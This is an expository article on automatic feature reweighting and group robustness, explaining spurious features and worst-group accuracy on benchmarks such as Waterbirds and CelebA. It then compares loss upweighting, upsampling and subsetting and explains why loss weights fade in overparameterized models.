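# Automatic Feature Reweighting: Countering Spurious Features Without Group Labels

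## Spurious features, groups and worst-group accuracy

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) is a machine-learning method that makes a trained classifier rely less on misleading cues in its training data. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues introduced it in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023). Classifiers often reach high accuracy by using a cue that is only correlated with the right answer, and they then fail on the rare examples where the correlation doesn't hold. AFR retrains the last layer of such a classifier with extra weight on the examples it predicts poorly, without needing labels for the misleading cue.

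### The classifier and its training objective

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. In a neural network this computation has two parts. The feature extractor, which holds nearly all of the network's parameters, turns the input x into a list of numbers z, the features. (ResNet-50, an image network common in this research, produces 2,048 of them.) The last layer is linear: for each class k it multiplies every feature by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, which gives a score s_k = w_k · z + b_k. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

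p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Some features may respond to webbed feet and others to waves. The weights in the last layer set how much each feature counts towards the answer "waterbird", so changing them changes what the classifier relies on, even if the features stay the same.

Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is. The usual one is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct class y. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all N training examples as small as possible:

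L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i −log p_{y_i}(x_i; θ)

Every example has the same weight, 1/N, in the objective, so a kind of example that makes up 1% of the data contributes 1% of the terms. The objective also does not depend on why a prediction is right.

### Waterbirds

The standard illustration is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs in the CUB collection and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The dataset is still in use, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

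The background here is a spurious feature, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no causal relation to it. The shape of the bill or the feet is a core feature, which bears on the label itself and keeps predicting it when the spurious correlation breaks. In the probabilistic terms of *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the spurious attribute depends on the label given the core features in the training data, but not in the test data. In the Waterbirds training set, a water background is 19 times as frequent among waterbirds as among landbirds, while in the test set it is equally frequent in both classes.

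A group consists of all examples that share a class label and a value of the spurious attribute, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. A group label is an annotation of an example's spurious attribute, which together with the class label determines the group. The training counts below come from Qiu and colleagues, and the validation counts come from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024). The last column is calculated for a hypothetical model that predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water and "landbird" otherwise.

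| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images | Accuracy from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 100% |

This model's average accuracy on the training images is (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795 = 95.0%, even though it uses no information about the bird. It misclassifies the other 240 images.

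The same counts show why the background is so useful to ERM. A model that ignores the image and always predicts the class frequencies (77% landbirds, 23% waterbirds) has an average cross-entropy of 0.54. Using only the background, and predicting the class frequencies for that background, lowers this to 0.17. The 240 misleading images account for about 72% of the remaining loss, so most of the further improvement available from using the birds comes from 5% of the training images. Real networks don't rely on the background alone. The ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues reached 97.3% average accuracy and still got 60.0% of its worst group right, so it must have used the birds to some degree.

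### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group. For the background-only model it is zero. Besides reflecting a concern for small groups, the measure gives a lower bound on accuracy when the group proportions change. If a future set of images mixes the same groups in proportions q_g, the model's accuracy on it will be Σ_g q_g · acc_g. This is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. No higher bound holds for every mixture, because one mixture consists of the worst group alone. (Sagawa and colleagues make this argument for the loss rather than for accuracy.) The bound assumes that examples within each group stay the same in kind, and it covers only mixtures of the listed groups.

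Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues divided each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. The background-only model therefore scores 50% on the test set. The convention, however, is to weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, which gives the same model 95%.

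Worst-group accuracy has two weaknesses that matter when comparing methods. First, it is noisy when groups are small. The test set of CelebA, a benchmark of celebrity faces, contains only 180 blond men, so at 80% accuracy the standard error for that group is about 3 percentage points. Second, accuracy within a group does not measure false alarms from the other class. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models and found that those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. They single out medical diagnosis as a field where this trade-off could be alarming.

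Waterbirds also contains wrong labels. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbird species with misleading names are labelled "waterbird", and that some backgrounds already had birds in them, so an image can show both classes. A classifier that correctly recognizes a mislabelled landbird is marked wrong. About 4% of the species labels in CUB, the source of the bird photographs, are also wrong according to *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), but confusing two landbird species doesn't change the Waterbirds label. After the corrections in *MaskTune*, an ERM model reached 80.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported on the original data. That gap probably overstates the effect of the errors, because ERM baselines on the uncorrected data vary a good deal (Qiu and colleagues cite one of 72.6%). Most researchers, including LaBonte and colleagues,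 still use the uncorrected version so that their results remain comparable with earlier ones.

### Four other benchmarks

**CelebA.** The task is to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. The spurious attribute is gender, since 94% of the blond people in the training set are women. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. *Just Train Twice* (2021) introduced an earlier method that retrains a whole network with extra weight on the examples the first network misclassified. It also counts non-blond women as a minority group, because the correlation fails for them, even though they are the largest group, with 71,629 images.

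Gender is also a weaker cue than the background is in Waterbirds. Only 24% of the women in the training set are blond, so a model using only gender would reach its highest accuracy, 85%, by predicting "not blond" for everyone.

**MultiNLI.** Each example is a pair of sentences, and the model must predict whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"). In the training data, 76% of pairs with such a word are contradictions. Three classes and two attribute values make six groups. The smallest, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs.

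In **CivilComments**, the task is to classify an online comment as toxic or not toxic. The spurious attribute is whether the comment mentions a demographic identity (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, another religion, Black or White).

Two versions of this benchmark are in circulation, with the same 269,038 training comments but different groups. One merges the eight identities into a single yes-or-no attribute. It has four groups, and the smallest contains 12,731 toxic comments that mention no identity. The other, from the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), crosses each identity separately with the label and so has 16 groups. These overlap, because a comment can mention several identities, and they leave out comments that mention none. The smallest of the 16 must be smaller than 12,731: comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data, which is under 10,800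 comments even before the split by toxicity. (Yang and colleagues use yet another selection, with 148,304 training comments and a smallest group of 1,003.)

The difference affects published comparisons. According to LaBonte and colleagues, the AFR and Just Train Twice papers used the version with 16 groups, while the deep feature reweighting (DFR) paper used the version with four. DFR is closely related to AFR and retrains the last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy is the minimum over a different set of groups in each version, so a gap of a point or two between results from the two versions means little.

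**Chest X-rays.** The model must detect pneumonia. The spurious attribute is whether an image comes from the NIH or CheXpert collection, because each source's machines leave their own marks in the image. *Chroma-VAE* (2022) assembled about 20,000 training images so that 90% of those from NIH were negative and 90% of those from CheXpert were positive. The smallest group has 855 images.

Qiu and colleagues describe those 855 as CheXpert images with pneumonia, but this looks like a mistake. It would make pneumonia about equally rare in both sources, so the source would not help predict pneumonia. Swapping the two CheXpert groups makes the counts fit the 90% design, and the smallest group is then CheXpert images without pneumonia.

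The 90% figure is a design choice, but the underlying problem is real. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2022), in *Demonstrating The Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-ray Image-based Diagnostics*, studied pneumonia detectors trained on images from the same two sources and found that unequal disease rates between the sources encourage a model to recognize the source instead of the illness. *When More is Less* (2023) found that features a network had learned for predicting disease were also enough to tell hospitals apart.

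### Access to group labels

How hard the problem is depends on where group labels exist. Yang and colleagues separate three situations: labels on both the training and the validation data, labels on the validation data only, and no labels anywhere. (Validation data are examples held out from training, on which a practitioner compares candidate models and chooses settings.)

When the training data has group labels, a method can use the groups in its training objective. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of the group that currently has the highest average loss, instead of the average loss over all examples as ERM does. Sagawa and colleagues applied group DRO to Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI.

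When only the validation data has group labels, the training objective cannot refer to groups, but the practitioner can still train many candidates, measure the worst-group accuracy of each and keep the best. AFR as published uses validation labels this way, as does Just Train Twice. "Without group labels" thus describes how AFR trains, but Qiu and colleagues state that they tuned its settings on a validation set with explicit spurious attributes. DFR makes stronger use of the validation labels by fitting parameters on them, so papers differ on how to classify it. Yang and colleagues list it among methods that do not need the attribute in training, while Qiu and colleagues list it among those that do.

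Validation labels are also more useful on Waterbirds than they would be on other datasets. The validation set has a quarter as many images as the training set but more than twice as many waterbirds on land, 133 against 56. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a typical validation set would be a random sample of the skewed training data, which would make choosing settings by worst-group accuracy harder and noisier.

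When there are no group labels, only class labels are available for training and for choosing between models. Yang and colleagues call this the hardest and most realistic setting.

Labels can be missing because nobody knows what to annotate. This problem doesn't arise in the benchmarks, where the spurious attribute is already named. Hospitals record the source of an X-ray, but *WILDS* cites evidence that the scanner or the technician within a single hospital can also affect a model, and a team has to suspect such a cue before it can label it. A rough guess can help, though the evidence comes from a case where the spurious attribute was already known. When Sagawa and colleagues gave group DRO "wearing lipstick" in place of gender on CelebA, along with four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 78.9%, compared with 37.8% for ERM with the same strong regularization.

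Group labels are also expensive to collect. For CivilComments, several crowdworkers had to read each of 450,000 comments and vote on which identities it mentioned. The number of groups also doubles with each yes-or-no attribute suspected of being spurious, so the lipstick experiment, with five such attributes and two classes, had 64 groups.

Some attributes are also sensitive. LaBonte and colleagues list privacy and fairness among the reasons why group annotations may be unavailable, and the attribute in CelebA is gender. An organization that wants its classifier to work equally well for men and women may be unwilling, or not permitted, to record its users' gender. Class labels raise these problems less, because supervised training requires them anyway.

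## Weighting the loss compared with resampling the data

AFR counteracts group imbalance by giving some examples more weight in the loss. Alternatives are to change how often each example appears in training or to delete examples from the larger groups. With unlimited data, all three approaches would favor the same classifier, but on real datasets their results can differ considerably.

### Three operations with inconsistent names

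Most neural networks train on mini-batches, which are small random selections of examples, and adjust their parameters after each batch. The definitions below follow LaBonte and colleagues, with class balancing as the example. Class balancing gives each class equal total influence.

Upweighting keeps all the data and multiplies the loss on chosen examples by a factor above one. To balance two classes, the factor for the smaller class is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. The Waterbirds training set has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so the loss on each waterbird is multiplied by 3.31.

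Upsampling leaves the loss unchanged and draws some examples more often than others. For each place in a mini-batch, it picks one of the classes with equal probability and then a random example from that class. A given waterbird image therefore comes up 3.31 times as often as a given landbird image.

Subsetting discards random examples from the larger classes until every class is the same size as the smallest. This happens once, before training starts, so the model never trains on the 2,569 landbirds removed from Waterbirds.

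With group labels, the same operations can balance groups instead of classes. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) defines group subsetting as keeping a random subset of each group, equal in size to the smallest group, and minimizing the ordinary average loss on those examples. On Waterbirds, this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 training images.

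Papers use these names inconsistently, so readers have to check what each paper did. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, call upsampling "reweighting", although they don't change the loss weights. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients*, use "reweighting" for loss weights and "resampling" for the other two operations.

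| Operation | LaBonte and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | An and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the loss | Upweighting | Not studied | Reweighting |
| Draw more often | Upsampling | Reweighting (RWY for classes, RWG for groups) | Resampling |
| Discard data | Subsetting | Subsampling (SUBY for classes, SUBG for groups) | Resampling |

Usage can vary within a single paper too. *Just Train Twice* mostly calls its treatment of misclassified examples "upsampling", but uses "upweight" for a baseline of the same kind. The name "deep feature reweighting" is also misleading, because the original method balances its data by subsetting. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) keeps the name but replaces subsetting with upsampling, using group-balanced mini-batches.

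### Equal expected gradients, unequal variance

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a mini-batch and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the step size.

Suppose the data contain two groups in shares f₁ and f₂, but the objective should count them in shares a₁ and a₂. For simplicity, An and colleagues assume that all members of a group have the same loss, V₁(θ) or V₂(θ), so the objective is a₁V₁ + a₂V₂.

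Upweighting draws from the data as they are, so an example from group i comes up with probability fᵢ, and its loss carries the weight aᵢ/fᵢ. The expected gradient is

f₁ · (a₁/f₁) ∇V₁ + f₂ · (a₂/f₂) ∇V₂ = a₁∇V₁ + a₂∇V₂

Upsampling draws group i with probability aᵢ and leaves the loss alone, which gives a₁∇V₁ + a₂∇V₂ directly. Inverse-frequency weighting is the case in which every group should count equally, so that each weight is proportional to 1/fᵢ. (The weights that LaBonte and colleagues use, 3.31 and 1 on Waterbirds, are larger than aᵢ/fᵢ by a constant factor of 1.54. With plain SGD that has the same effect as a higher learning rate.)

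The variance is the mean of the squared gradient minus the square of the mean gradient. The means agree, so any difference must come from the mean of the square:

- upsampling: a₁(∇V₁)² + a₂(∇V₂)²
- upweighting: f₁(a₁/f₁)²(∇V₁)² + f₂(a₂/f₂)²(∇V₂)² = (a₁²/f₁)(∇V₁)² + (a₂²/f₂)(∇V₂)²

Compared with upsampling, upweighting thus multiplies each group's contribution to the mean square by the group's loss weight, aᵢ/fᵢ. A rare group with a weight of 6 adds six times as much, because its examples are drawn a sixth as often but each squared term is 36 times as large. A common group, whose weight is below 1, adds less.

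If the gradients are about equally large in all groups, the ratio of the two mean squares is the sum of aᵢ²/fᵢ, which exceeds 1 whenever the shares aᵢ and fᵢ differ. The ratio for class balancing is 1.4 on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 2.5 on CivilComments. The ratio for group balancing on Waterbirds is 7.3, mostly because there are only 56 waterbirds on land.

### A minimum that upweighting makes unstable

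An and colleagues show how the extra variance can affect a model with a single parameter θ. The loss of group 1 is a parabola with a minimum of −0.5 at θ = −1, and it is flat for positive θ. The loss of group 2 is a parabola with the same minimum at θ = 1, and it is flat for negative θ. With population shares of 0.4 and 0.6, the combined loss is −0.2 at θ = −1 and −0.3 at θ = 1, so θ = 1 is the better minimum. The groups' shares in the data, however, are 0.9 and 0.1, so the correct loss weights are 0.44 and 6. The learning rate is 0.5, and each step uses one example.

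Near θ = 1, an example from group 1 has a gradient of zero and leaves θ where it is. An example from group 2 with loss weight w multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηw. Under upsampling w is 1, so the distance halves, and this happens with probability 0.6. Under upweighting w is 6 and the factor is 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, so θ overshoots and lands on the other side, twice as far away. This happens with probability 0.1. In one step, the expected squared distance therefore changes by a factor of

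- upsampling: 0.4 × 1² + 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.55
- upweighting: 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × (−2)² = 1.30

The minimum is stable if this factor is at most 1, so upsampling keeps θ near the better minimum and upweighting does not. With upweighting, a run that starts at θ = 1.1 leaves that minimum after five examples from group 2, which take about 50 steps to come up. These examples move θ to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and then −2.2, where the loss of group 1 pulls it towards −1. At θ = −1 the factor for upweighting is 0.64, so θ stays at the worse minimum.

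An and colleagues write the same factor as a sum of two terms, one from the average step and one from the noise:

- upsampling: 0.49 + 0.06 = 0.55
- upweighting: 0.49 + 0.81 = 1.30

Upweighting and upsampling have the same average step, which would bring θ 30% closer to the minimum each time, and differ only in their noise. A lower learning rate also solves the problem here, because upweighting is stable when ηw is at most 2, which means a learning rate of up to 1/3. Upsampling is stable at rates up to 2.

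An and colleagues found that a lower learning rate does not always help. In a variant with V-shaped losses and a learning rate of 0.12, the upweighted run started at θ = 0.9, next to the better minimum, and still ended up at −1, while the upsampled run stayed near the better minimum. This happened because the variance of the noise under upweighting depends on θ. It is about 3.2 near the better minimum, where the rare group drives the updates, and about 0.02 near the worse one, so random fluctuations carry θ out of the better minimum much more easily than they carry it back. Under upsampling, the variance is about 0.24 near both minima.

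The theory describes one example per step, but real training averages the gradient over many. In the parabola problem, averaging over two examples halves the noise term and lowers the factor from 1.30 to 0.90, which is stable. With 32 examples, the factor is 0.52. The parabola problem proves that two objectives with the same expected gradient can train differently, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens with ordinary settings.

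Experiments in the same paper suggest how large the effect is in small networks. One network predicted whether a bank's client would subscribe to a deposit, from data with 7.9 refusals for every subscription. Averaged over ten runs with mini-batches of 100, the area under the ROC curve (the probability that a random subscriber gets a higher score than a random non-subscriber) was 0.928 without correction, 0.931 with upweighting and 0.952 with upsampling. In a regression on California house prices, the mean squared error was 14% to 17% higher with upweighting than with upsampling. Neither experiment involved a spurious feature or measured worst-group accuracy.

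### Full-batch training removes this noise

If every step uses the whole dataset, the gradient is exactly the weighted sum that mini-batches estimate. The noise term disappears, and the factor in the example falls to 0.49. Upsampling then has no advantage, because its gradient approaches the same sum as the batches grow.

Qiu and colleagues retrain AFR's last layer with full-batch gradient descent. This is practical because the feature extractor doesn't change, so they can compute each example's features once, store them, and then fit only a linear layer. The cross-entropy loss of a linear layer is also convex, so training can't get stuck in an inferior minimum. Both parts of the argument against upweighting therefore fail for AFR. However, full-batch training can't remove the error that comes from having few minority examples, and a large weight on a handful of images makes the result depend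 heavily on those images.

### Long training on CelebA, CivilComments and Waterbirds

The noise argument is about the difference between upweighting and upsampling. In LaBonte and colleagues' experiments, those two methods behaved alike and only subsetting differed.

They fine-tuned entire pretrained networks with each form of class balancing, using three random seeds per configuration. For Waterbirds and CelebA they used ConvNeXt-V2 Base, an image network with 88 million parameters, and for CivilComments they used the language model BERT Base. They left out MultiNLI because its classes are already balanced. They deliberately did not stop training early, and on CelebA they trained for about three times the usual number of steps.

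On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under both upweighting and upsampling rose and then collapsed during training, until it was no better than without class balancing. It did not collapse under subsetting. On Waterbirds, accuracy did not collapse under upweighting or upsampling, and subsetting did worst. Two other families of image networks, Swin Transformer and ResNet, showed the same patterns on the two image datasets.

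The group structure explains part of this. The table gives the smaller group within each class, and its last two columns are calculated from the group sizes.

| Group | Training examples | Share of training set | Share after class balancing | Expected number left by subsetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2.5% | 56 |
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 56 |
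| CelebA: non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 24.1% | 11,717 |
| CelebA: blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 1,387 |
| CivilComments: non-toxic, identity mentioned | 90,337 | 33.6% | 18.9% | 11,557 |
| CivilComments: toxic, no identity mentioned | 12,731 | 4.7% | 20.9% | 12,731 |

In Waterbirds, the larger class contains a small minority group, landbirds on water, and subsetting cuts it from 184 images to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the harm to the group's falling proportion, but that can't be the full explanation, because upweighting and upsampling lower its share of the objective to the same 2.5%. Unlike subsetting, they still use all 184 images. In CelebA, the larger class has no small group, so subsetting removes non-blond people, who are plentiful, and keeps every blond man.

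LaBonte and colleagues suspect that the collapse comes from overfitting to the minority group within the smaller class. In CelebA, class-balanced upsampling draws each image of a blond man 5.7 times as often as each image of a non-blond person, and upweighting multiplies the loss by the same factor. Over long training, the network can memorize these faces instead of learning what blond hair looks like on a man. Subsetting gives the group the same share of the objective without drawing its images more often than the others.

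The paper states this as a belief without testing it directly, and two facts fit it poorly. In CivilComments, toxic comments that mention no identity make up 42% of the toxic class, so they are hardly rare within it, although training does repeat the whole class 7.8 times as often as the other. On Waterbirds, 100 epochs (passes through the data) of upsampling would show each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 215 times, compared with about 67 times for each blond man in 20 epochs on CelebA, yet Waterbirds shows no collapse. The ratio between the classes seems to matter more than the number of repetitions. Gradient noise is an unlikely cause, since the collapse also occurs with upsampling.

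Group labels do not prevent the collapse. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the comparison but balanced the true groups instead of the classes. Worst-group accuracy still dropped sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments with both upweighting and upsampling, and it also dropped on MultiNLI with upweighting. Zhang co-authored the 2024 paper, so this is an extension by the same team. A method that perfectly identified the minority examples could therefore still fail if it trained the whole network for too long with weights that balance the groups.

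### Combining subsetting and upsampling

LaBonte and colleagues propose combining subsetting with upsampling. Their method first discards random examples from the larger class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, such as 3:1, and then upsamples the smaller class until the two are balanced. The method is equivalent to subsetting alone if the chosen ratio is 1:1, and to upsampling alone if it is the dataset's original ratio.

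At a 3:1 class ratio on CivilComments, training keeps about 91,500 of the 238,500 non-toxic comments and draws each toxic comment 3 times as often as each remaining non-toxic one, instead of the 7.8 times needed if it kept them all. At 2:1 on Waterbirds, it keeps about 111 landbirds on water, twice as many as subsetting does.

At the best ratio for each dataset, the mixture reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 79.9% for upsampling, and 77.6% on CivilComments, where it also beat all three simple methods. The margin on Waterbirds is small for an average of three runs. On CelebA the mixture reduced the collapse, but plain subsetting was still better, at 74.1%. Discarding data seems necessary to the method, since keeping all the data and only sampling the classes at an intermediate ratio gave worse results because the classes stayed partly imbalanced.

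### Simple balancing with careful tuning

Three years earlier, Idrissi and colleagues had judged upsampling more favorably. They compared balancing methods with ERM, Just Train Twice and group DRO on the same four benchmarks, using ResNet-50 and BERT. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. They then chose the settings and the stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. The table gives test worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

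| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| Class upsampling | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Class subsetting | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
| Group upsampling | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
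| Group subsetting | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |

Class upsampling, which needs no group labels for training, beat the more complicated Just Train Twice by 2.1 points on average. Group subsetting came within 1.7 points of group DRO (80.5%) and took about a seventh of the time per epoch. Group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI, where it reached 78.0%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words are too weak a cue there to justify discarding data to balance the groups.

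The MultiNLI column also shows how noisy such comparisons are. Its classes are so close in size that class subsetting removes only 309 of 206,175 examples (0.15%), yet the result is 2.7 points below ERM. Removing so few examples is unlikely to explain that drop, so gaps of two or three points elsewhere in the table are weak evidence of a real difference.

From these results Idrissi and colleagues recommended trying group subsetting first and advised against class subsetting. The 2024 experiments qualify the second piece of advice, since class subsetting did best on CelebA once training ran long. They also show how much the good results of upsampling owe to tuning. Idrissi and colleagues could stop each run at its peak because they had group labels for validation, which is exactly what a practitioner without such labels lacks. Their own data point the same way. When they allowed only weak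 regularization and no early stopping, class upsampling lost 6.5 points on average and group upsampling lost 12, while group subsetting lost 1.5. (Loss weights and sampling rates can also lose their effect in networks large enough to fit every example, which is a related but separate problem.)

LaBonte and colleagues write that the earlier paper by Idrissi and colleagues showed a collapse only for a linear classifier on synthetic data. This slightly understates the earlier findings, which also include upsampling peaking early and then declining on the real benchmarks.

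One of their results doesn't fit the later explanation. Class subsetting scored 10 points below ERM on CivilComments, although the larger class there contains no small minority group. The loss of data may be the cause, since class subsetting discards 77% of the comments. Theory also supports discarding data in some cases. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that when the data have heavy tails (frequent extreme values), cutting all groups to the same size lowers the worst-group error of a maximum-margin linear classifier, which separates the classes by the widest possible gap. Whether a given network's features have heavy tails has to be tested empirically.

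Idrissi and colleagues argue that early-stopped upsampling also resembles subsetting because a short run draws only some of the majority examples. They estimate that the best group-upsampling run on CelebA had used 44% of the majority examples after three epochs. But their formula gives 44% after one epoch and 83% after three, so the resemblance is weaker than they suggest.

### When the choice matters

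The choice matters most when the whole network trains for a long time on strongly imbalanced classes, without group labels to show when to stop. Subsetting is then safer if it leaves enough data and the larger class contains no small group. If the larger class does contain one, as in Waterbirds, upsampling or a mixture is better. Upweighting and upsampling should differ noticeably mainly with large weights, small mini-batches and high learning rates.

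The choice between weighting and resampling matters much less when only the last layer is trained. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) combined each kind of class balancing in full training with each kind in last-layer retraining, on the same four benchmarks. On CelebA, full training with upweighting gave very poor worst-group accuracy. Retraining that network's last layer with any of the three balancing methods could bring it to within one standard deviation of the best fully trained model, which had used subsetting. The researchers' explanation is that a linear layer on fixed features does not suffer from the instability of full training. They used three seeds per configuration, so they could have missed differences of a few points.

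AFR belongs to this second case. It retrains one linear layer on the full batch, so replacing its loss weights with upsampling should change almost nothing. Group subsetting would be a substantial change even if group labels were available. AFR retrains on a fifth of the Waterbirds training set, which has 959 images but only about 11 waterbirds on land, so cutting all four groups to that size would leave about 44 images.

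## When loss weights lose their effect

Full-batch training removes the gradient noise that upweighting adds, but weights can still have little effect when a model is overparameterized, meaning it has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. Weights matter when reducing errors on some examples increases errors on others. An overparameterized model can fit all the examples at once, so long training can produce much the same classifier whatever the weights are.

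### Separable data and the maximum-margin classifier

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, gives each example x the score f(x) = θ · x + b. The margin of an example is m = y · f(x), which is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), is the cross-entropy for two classes, and for large margins it is almost equal to e^(−m).

The data are linearly separable if some choice of θ and b makes every margin positive. In that case the loss has no minimum, because doubling θ and b doubles every margin and lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore enlarges the parameters indefinitely. The decision boundary depends only on the direction of (θ, b), meaning the sizes of the parameters relative to each other.

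Giving an example the weight c changes its loss to

c · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln c))

so the weight acts like a fixed deduction from the margin. For a weight of 256, the deduction is 5.5. It dominates while the margins are around 1 and hardly matters once they are in the hundreds. In the long run, the examples with the smallest margins account for nearly all of the loss, and the parameters approach the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for parameters of a given size. This is the maximum-margin classifier, and it depends only on where the examples lie.

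*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple intuition for why loss weights lose their effect. A weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of the example, and extra copies in the same place don't change which boundary leaves the widest gap. The same argument applies to upsampling.

A problem with two examples shows how slowly the effect of the weights fades. A positive example with weight 256 is at x = 1, and a negative one with weight 1 is at x = −1. The loss is e^(−m), where m is the margin, and training starts from zero with very small steps. If t is the number of steps times the learning rate, the margins are ln(1 + 512t) and ln(1 + 2t). Without the weights, the boundary would stay at x = 0. With them, it starts at −0.99, close to the negative example, and moves to −0.70 at t = 1, −0.34 at t = 100 and −0.16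 at t = 1,000,000.

### How the effect fades in neural networks

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, looked for the same behavior in neural networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each from the CIFAR-10 collection, and tried 17 class weightings between 256:1 and 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that share had no clear relation to the weights.

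The final networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison somewhat favors the first figure, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting before computing it, and voting removes random disagreement. The fading of the weights' effect doesn't depend on that figure, and it also occurred when they mislabeled 5% of the training images, since the network could still fit all of them.

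In an experiment that fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. Practitioners typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so training can end while the weights still have an effect.

L2 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the squared parameters, preserved part of the effect. It keeps the parameters from growing without limit, so the deduction of ln c stays significant. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, doesn't limit the parameters in this way and did not preserve the effect. Batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals, preserved some of the effect in a residual network, for reasons that remain unclear.

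Byrd and Lipton point out that with L2 regularization, the effect of a given loss weight, such as 10, depends on the strength of the penalty, and they know of no principled way to match one to the other. In a small replication by Vo (2025), *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, differences between the weightings disappeared after about 230 epochs, and L2 regularization restored some effect only when the two classes were equally large. With class ratios from 4:1 to 16:1, where a correction is needed, weighting did not help with or without the penalty. Vo tested only one penalty strength, so a stronger one might have worked, and ran each setting only three times.

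Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supply a proof for linear classifiers. For separable data and weights between 1/M and M, they show that the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

(ln n + D + M) / (γ* · ln t)

Here n is the number of examples, t is the number of steps and γ* is the maximum margin. D measures the mismatch between the weights and the examples' contributions to the maximum-margin classifier, which come only from the examples closest to the boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how soon training gets close to the maximum-margin direction but don't change that direction. AFR's extra weight on hard examples would therefore only speed up convergence if the data were separable and training never stopped. Convergence is slow for any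 weights because of the logarithm, so halving the bound reached after t steps takes t² steps in total.

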